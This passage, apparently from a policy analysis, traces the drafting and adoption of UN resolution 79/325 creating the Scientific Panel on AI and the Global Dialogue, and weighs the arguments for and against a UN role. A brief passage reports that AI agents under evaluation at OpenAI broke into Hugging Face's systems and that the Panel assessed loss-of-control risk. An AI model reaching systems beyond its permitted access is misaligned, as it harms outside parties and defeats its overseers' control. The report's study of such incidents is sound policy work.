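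Tucker and colleagues had found a related weakness two months earlier. The Panel had named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but its report did not include the amounts or conditions of the funding, or declarations of members' interests. They added that this was not evidence of capture. Other scientific bodies offered models. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of individual declarations, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports, and the IPCC has a standing committee that reviews confidential declarations. Tucker and colleagues wanted the Panel to publish full declarations and to have a committee like the IPCC's, with rules on when members must step aside. Nothing in resolution 79/325 prevents this, and it would probably do more for the Panel's credibility than a stricter nationality cap.

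### Civilian AI and existing research

States had already limited the whole Compact to the non-military domain. The ambassadors recalled this in the preamble of revision 2, then gradually made the exclusion more explicit. In revision 3, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* of 24 June, they wrote that the resolution "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". By revision 4, the limit also covered "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", which made it harder for either body to take up military AI later.

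Global Partners Digital objected that the limit might exclude many dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military applications. Police and armies can both use a system that identifies faces in a crowd, for example, and the human rights questions overlap. The final wording excludes AI "for military purposes", which describes a use rather than a type of technology. On that reading, the Panel may study police use of facial recognition even if soldiers use the same software. It would have more difficulty studying evidence from a battlefield, even if that evidence were relevant to civilian safety. Russia told the Assembly that the limit should apply strictly, and that existing talks on autonomous weapons and disarmament already covered military uses.

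The other restriction, to existing research, came earlier. Under the zero draft, the Panel would have identified "model biases", and its methods would have included "undertaking analysis". ICC asked the ambassadors to state clearly that the Panel would not conduct new research, and wanted it to collate work from bodies such as the OECD and national AI safety institutes. By revision 1, the task was "synthesising and analysing existing research", and "capabilities" had been dropped from the list of subjects. Several governments had also warned against duplication, so the change cannot be attributed to business groups alone.

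In revision 2, the ambassadors added that the annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel may explain what researchers know about a policy's effects but should not tell governments to adopt it.

A practical argument for these limits is that the Panel has to report every year, which leaves little time for original experiments. The IPCC takes six to seven years over an assessment. But the Panel has to rely on research that others choose to fund and publish, and Oweke noted that industry pays for much of it and favours commercial applications over the study of social effects. This would be a problem even if the Panel included no company employees.

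### What the Dialogue should produce

Under the zero draft, the Dialogue's Co-Chairs would write a summary of each meeting, and governments would not have to agree on anything. The Group of 77 wanted more than this, and in revision 1 the ambassadors proposed a declaration on AI governance, with consultations before each Dialogue in New York and adoption by the Assembly. In revision 2 they replaced the declaration with a "substantive chapter" on AI governance in the high-level review of the Compact.

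Revision 3 was more ambitious, proposing that two new co-facilitators lead consultations on a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance, to be adopted before the review. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) describes this as a contentious point in the negotiations. That is unsurprising, since the Nordic countries had opposed any negotiated outcome from the Dialogue and this proposal called for a full resolution. Revision 3 also made it less certain that the review would address the future of the two bodies. It said the review "may" consider their terms of reference, where revision 2 had said they "shall be reviewed".

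On 17 July the ambassadors proposed a compromise in revision 4, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*. The co-facilitators of the high-level review would lead negotiations on a declaration "reflecting common understandings on priority areas", which companies and civil society groups could endorse. The declaration would feed into the review and would no longer be a separate resolution, but governments would still have to negotiate its text.

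### The silence procedure and the adoption

The ambassadors had told governments on 4 June that they intended to begin a silence procedure soon after the next consultation. They needed two more revisions first, so the deadline for objections came only on 18 July, with revision 4. If no government had objected by then, that text could have gone to the Assembly.

Instead the ambassadors produced revision 5, dated 1 August. They had called revision 4 the "final draft", so at least one government very likely objected. The United Nations calendar of the talks stops at revision 4 and does not record who broke the silence, or whether anyone formally did. The Assembly's President circulated a final draft with a letter dated 18 August, which the UN published together with revision 5 as *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025).

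The adopted text restored the reference to state nominations, a concession to developing countries, and brought back the nationality cap alongside the limit on affiliations. The largest change, as CADE also judged, was to the Dialogue's result. "Negotiations" on a declaration became "consultations" to agree on "common understandings", and the task moved from the co-facilitators of the review to the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue. That wording suited governments that disliked negotiated outcomes, while the Group of 77 could still say that states had to agree on something.

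The Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August without a vote, although several governments expressed reservations. Argentina dissociated itself from the whole text. The European Union called the process "tougher than expected" and was "not entirely satisfied" with the result. The Group of 77 joined the consensus but warned that its flexibility did not mean it would compromise on its core priorities, above all help for developing countries to build their own AI capacity. Iran said more bluntly that others had "largely disregarded" demands from the group, including a plenary and a negotiated outcome from the Dialogue every two years.

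Governments also adopted the text without knowing its full cost. Before the decision, a UN official estimated some of the new expenses at 12,800 dollars for 2025 and 60,000 to 100,000 dollars a year afterwards, according to the UN transcript. The estimate excluded travel for Panel members, which voluntary contributions would have to cover, and meetings whose format was still undecided. The official added that the UN's ability to carry out the mandate would depend on available cash. The resolution calls for support "within existing resources", which only partly settles the funding question the Compact had left open.

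The second Dialogue is planned for New York on 3–4 May 2027, alongside the UN's forum on science, technology and innovation. The President of the General Assembly appoints its two Co-Chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The resolution requires these Co-Chairs to seek the common understandings, rather than Estonia and El Salvador, which co-chaired the first Dialogue. Spain and Costa Rica have no formal part in this task.

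The Co-Chairs will probably have to do most of this work outside the meeting, because its two days must also make room for ministers, thematic discussions and the Panel's report. They need a result in time for the high-level review, at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. On the day the Assembly adopted the resolution, the United States told it that such an agreement was unnecessary and would undermine frank discussion. The resolution provides no alternative procedure if governments cannot agree, and the review would then have only the Co-Chairs' summaries to work from.

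## Gómez Hernández's case for a United Nations role, and the objections

*Can the U.N. save us from the AI reckoning?*, a mid-2025 interview in the magazine Envoy, contains Gómez Hernández's fullest public explanation of why the UN should be involved at all. Governments were still negotiating at the time, and he spoke more freely than he could in his role as co-facilitator.

### The argument in the interview

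Gómez Hernández first argued that "AI is going so fast." Companies, universities and governments were already holding meetings on AI, but he thought the world could not "depend on the initiative of a company, a university, or a country" to host them. It needed "an organized framework for action", which the UN would provide. Specialists from each field would then identify the weak points, including those of the multilateral system. The magazine paraphrased him as saying that no one could determine "whether there should be regulation" until they had done so.

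Gómez Hernández's case is modest. He left open whether the world needed new rules, and he did not ask for a treaty or a regulator. He repeatedly stressed balance, especially between the public and private sectors, and said regulation should aim at equitable development and respect for human rights. He also thought AI could make "an extraordinary contribution toward building a better society".

The article as a whole is much more alarming. The journalist, not the ambassador, imagines "a superhuman intelligence running wild" and quotes scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stephen Hawking on the dangers of advanced AI.

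Spain went further on 12 February 2026, after the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members. Its representative, speaking also for Costa Rica, told the Assembly that AI demanded "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". The United Nations summary of the meeting calls the speaker "he" but does not name him. He may have been Gómez Hernández, but missions also send deputies to speak, as Japan did in January 2025, so the statement is best attributed to the two governments.

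The speaker also quoted Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, as saying that AI might be unstoppable but could not be ungovernable. Sánchez had said this at the UN the previous September, adding that no country could solve the problems of AI alone (Sánchez, 2025, *Intervención del presidente del Gobierno, Pedro Sánchez*).

Taken literally, the February claim is too strong, because states do make their own AI rules. Morocco's delegate told the Assembly in June 2026 that more than 80 countries were writing them, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). But the delegate also gave a better version of the Spanish argument, which is that AI crosses borders while national rules apply only within them.

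### Can a yearly report keep up?

Few people dispute that AI is moving quickly. RTVE's *La ONU propone un pacto para proteger a los menores* (2026) reports António Guterres as saying that AI gained a billion users in two years, while the internet took 15. But this speed is an awkward argument for giving the job to the UN, because almost twenty months passed between the two ambassadors' appointment and the Panel's first findings, and the Panel's main product is an annual report. The European Union, which supports the Panel, pointed out at the June briefing that AI capabilities "are evolving faster than annual reporting cycles".

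The Panel worked quickly once it had members. It had less than five months to produce its preliminary report, and most members attended two or three meetings a week, according to Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs it. The other Co-Chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, told governments that agreement among 40 people pulls a text towards the centre. She asked them to read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

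Resolution 79/325 also lets the Panel publish thematic briefs between annual reports. In June Ressa said the subjects under discussion included the environment, child safety and how well existing governance instruments work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) announced on 21 September that the first brief instead assessed a breach that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

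The Panel evidently managed to change its plans and assess a new event within months. That is too slow to help contain an incident, but fast enough to give governments an assessment of one well before the next annual report, due for the Dialogue of May 2027.

### Other forums already exist

In the interview, Gómez Hernández contrasted the UN with a single company, university or country, but other international forums are more serious competitors. In *How the UN Can Play a Constructive but Limited Role*, a February 2025 response to the two ambassadors' ten questions, Ryan Nabil (2025) warned that the new bodies could waste scarce UN resources by repeating the work of the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the Internet Governance Forum. Nabil directs technology policy at the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a research group in Washington, and wrote in his own name.

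Some evidence supports this worry. In June the United Kingdom asked how the Panel would avoid duplicating the International AI Safety Report, a non-UN assessment that Bengio also chaired. Ressa replied that the Panel had relied on that report's synthesis of AI's impacts and risks. The UN also has trouble coordinating its own work. At the Geneva Dialogue in July, a UNESCO official counted 623 AI initiatives across 66 UN entities, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Only 87 initiatives involved more than one entity.

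Even so, Nabil accepted much of the ambassador's case. Many existing initiatives bring together countries from one region or with similar politics, and he thought the UN could be one of the few places where governments with very different views and resources debate AI. He thought this would be particularly valuable for smaller developing countries. The world's AI summits have also depended on one host government after another, and Gómez Hernández wanted to end that dependence.

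### Spain's stake

That dependence also continues under the UN framework, and Spain is the clearest example. In his September 2025 speech, Sánchez announced a voluntary contribution of 3 million euros to put the UN's AI proposals into practice, but did not say how the UN would divide it. He also offered to host the Panel's first meeting and presented Valencia as the home of a new UN laboratory on AI governance, which he expected to make the city a hub for innovation and international cooperation.

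The Panel met in Madrid in April 2026, in the lower house of parliament. Its members discussed the structure and scope of their report and created the small editorial group that coordinated the drafting. Bengio later called the meeting "an unequivocal success" and asked governments to pay for more like it. Spain's hospitality clearly helped the Panel, but the Panel is a standing UN body and had needed one country's invitation to meet in person.

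Spain benefited in return, with its Ministry for Digital Transformation (2026) presenting the Panel as consolidating the country's leadership in global AI governance. The ministry also noted that the Spanish government was financing the Valencia laboratory. Sánchez had linked that laboratory to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which also coordinates the Panel's Secretariat. The Panel says the Secretariat does not direct its scientific work.

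Sánchez also opened the Madrid meeting with a political speech. According to La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist" artificial intelligence* (2026), he told the experts that five companies controlled almost 60% of the world market for generative AI and that the United States held 74% of AI computing power. He called this "silent colonialism" and an oligarchy. He was still making this case in September 2026, when he called for a global alliance for responsible AI against "tech oligarchs" (Mosos Franco, 2026, *Sánchez reclama una alianza global para una IA responsable*). The Panel's members did not have to agree with him, but a government that already distrusted them could easily have held the speech against the Panel.

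None of this makes Gómez Hernández's argument wrong. The public announcements came after the Assembly had adopted the resolution, and there is no sign that they influenced the drafts. But he was defending his government's policy. Sánchez told an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that Spain wanted global governance with the UN as its "vehicle of choice", according to La Moncloa (2026). The ambassador's interview should count as advocacy, and his praise for the UN process should carry less weight than similar praise from a government with no stake in it.

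### The charge of overreach

The United States rejected the idea that the UN should provide the framework. Before the February vote, its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition.

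The complaint about the mandate is weak, since neither body can regulate anything. The one about priorities is more reasonable, given doubts about whether the UN could fund both bodies.

The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. Few governments shared the American objection strongly enough to vote with it, but the margin is weaker evidence of whether the Panel and the Dialogue can be effective without American cooperation. Kawamori's *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* quotes Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the first Dialogue, as saying that the leading developers are "basically concentrated in two countries", the United States and China.

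Nabil made a narrower version of the American argument. He thought the Dialogue should not aim for binding rules, because the UN cannot enforce them and governments can fit their own policies to local conditions. He thought formal agreements might come instead from smaller groups of like-minded countries. Resolution 79/325 is much closer to Nabil's position than to the American description of the resolution.

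Member states had agreed on how to study and discuss AI, but some supporters of the resolution described a broader agreement. Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue*, wrote that all 193 member states had reached consensus on how to govern AI. Six months after the agreement, the United States voted against the people chosen to study AI.

### Washington and the companies

Gómez Hernández had been fairly optimistic about the United States. He assumed that Washington had supervised its mission in the negotiations, although the journalist suspected this was "too much to assume". The United States did not yet have a confirmed ambassador to the UN.

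At first, events seemed to support his argument. The United States criticised the resolution in August 2025 but let it pass without a vote, although it was willing to force votes on other texts. That same morning, it requested a vote on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only country to oppose that text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

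By February 2026 the United States openly opposed the Panel. More than thirty delegations, including China, Russia and the United Kingdom, spoke when Bengio and Ressa briefed the Assembly in June, but the United States did not. El Plural's *OpenAI y Anthropic, sobre los riesgos de la IA ante la ONU* (2026) reports that it did take part in a Security Council debate on AI in September, where it and China set out opposing positions. That is consistent with its view that the UN should keep to peace and security. Washington was paying attention, as the ambassador had assumed, but this did not lead to support.

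Later events have been more consistent with his remarks about companies. He told Envoy that the big technology companies had attended the consultations and agreed on the need for governance. Technology companies also took part in the Geneva Dialogue, and OpenAI and Anthropic appeared before the Security Council in September.

But a company can agree on the need for "governance" without committing to much, because the word covers anything from voluntary standards to binding law. Envoy itself reported that many technology leaders were lobbying against AI regulation in Washington. In Geneva, a panellist who works with AI companies said that when founders hear the word, they first worry that governance will slow them down. She wanted common standards for evaluating AI, flexible rules for using it, and incentives for responsible companies. She also feared that rules could be out of date by the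 time governments finished them.

### Evidence before rules

In the last step of the ambassador's argument, experts identify the problems before governments decide whether to regulate. This step is the most appealing and probably the hardest to defend. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Spain's mission to the UN gave the official reason for this step, describing the Panel as a link between science and policy that would help countries anticipate problems (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel*, 2025).

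The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's own *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, suggests that this order can fail. It warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to govern AI well but may find it is too late to act once the evidence is clear.

Bengio told the Assembly in June that researchers need months or years to study a technology's effects, while companies deploy it without waiting for the results. Governments therefore have to make some decisions under uncertainty, and some of these will turn out to be too cautious and others not cautious enough. He suggested that governments weigh how much is at stake.

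In its September brief, the Panel found that stopping one incident gives no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents, particularly as the agents become more capable and harder to monitor. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either. A government that waited for experts to settle the question before considering rules might wait a long time. The ambassador's sequence works better as a cycle, in which governments act on the evidence they have and revise their decisions after each report. He did not suggest this in the interview, but nothing he said rules it out.

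Governments also disagree about whether the experts should make recommendations. At the June briefing, the Group of 77 asked for "concrete and actionable recommendations", while India and Switzerland wanted the Panel to stay out of policy. Bengio replied that the Panel does not make recommendations, because doing so would quickly politicise it.

Gómez Hernández wanted the experts to find the weaknesses of the multilateral system and also to "commit to multilateralism". A scientist can do both, but one who starts with that commitment will find it harder to convince a government that doubts the UN's role. Nabil had asked for a neutral panel that reported disagreements openly. The Panel partly met this request by letting any member record a dissent at the end of the preliminary report, though none did.

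### Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In the United Nations press release *La ONU inaugura el Diálogo Global con un llamamiento urgente* (2026), Guterres said the meeting brought all countries together to discuss AI for the first time. Spain sent its digital minister, Óscar López. Europa Press' *Óscar López participa en el primer Diálogo Global de la ONU* (2026) credited Spain and Costa Rica with driving the initiative. RTVE's headline mentioned only Spain, although Spain did not chair the meeting.

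The attendance mattered most for Gómez Hernández's purposes. Ministers, companies, researchers and campaigners discussed AI in a forum that no single country or company controlled, with a new scientific report available to them. Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, co-chaired the discussion on AI safety. Nabil could have agreed with her description of effective governance, which eTrade for all reported as "not uniformity, but the ability to connect different approaches".

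The results were more modest. The UN proposed a pact to protect children from AI, and its agencies launched an improved online directory of their AI projects, training courses and fellowships, but neither committed any government to act. Before the meeting, Ressa had told UN News that the UN was the right body to deal with AI, and then asked, "will its Member States move?" Guterres was still pressing them in November, when he asked countries to adopt AI safety measures within a year (Euronews, *Guterres reclama medidas de seguridad para la IA en un año*, 2026).
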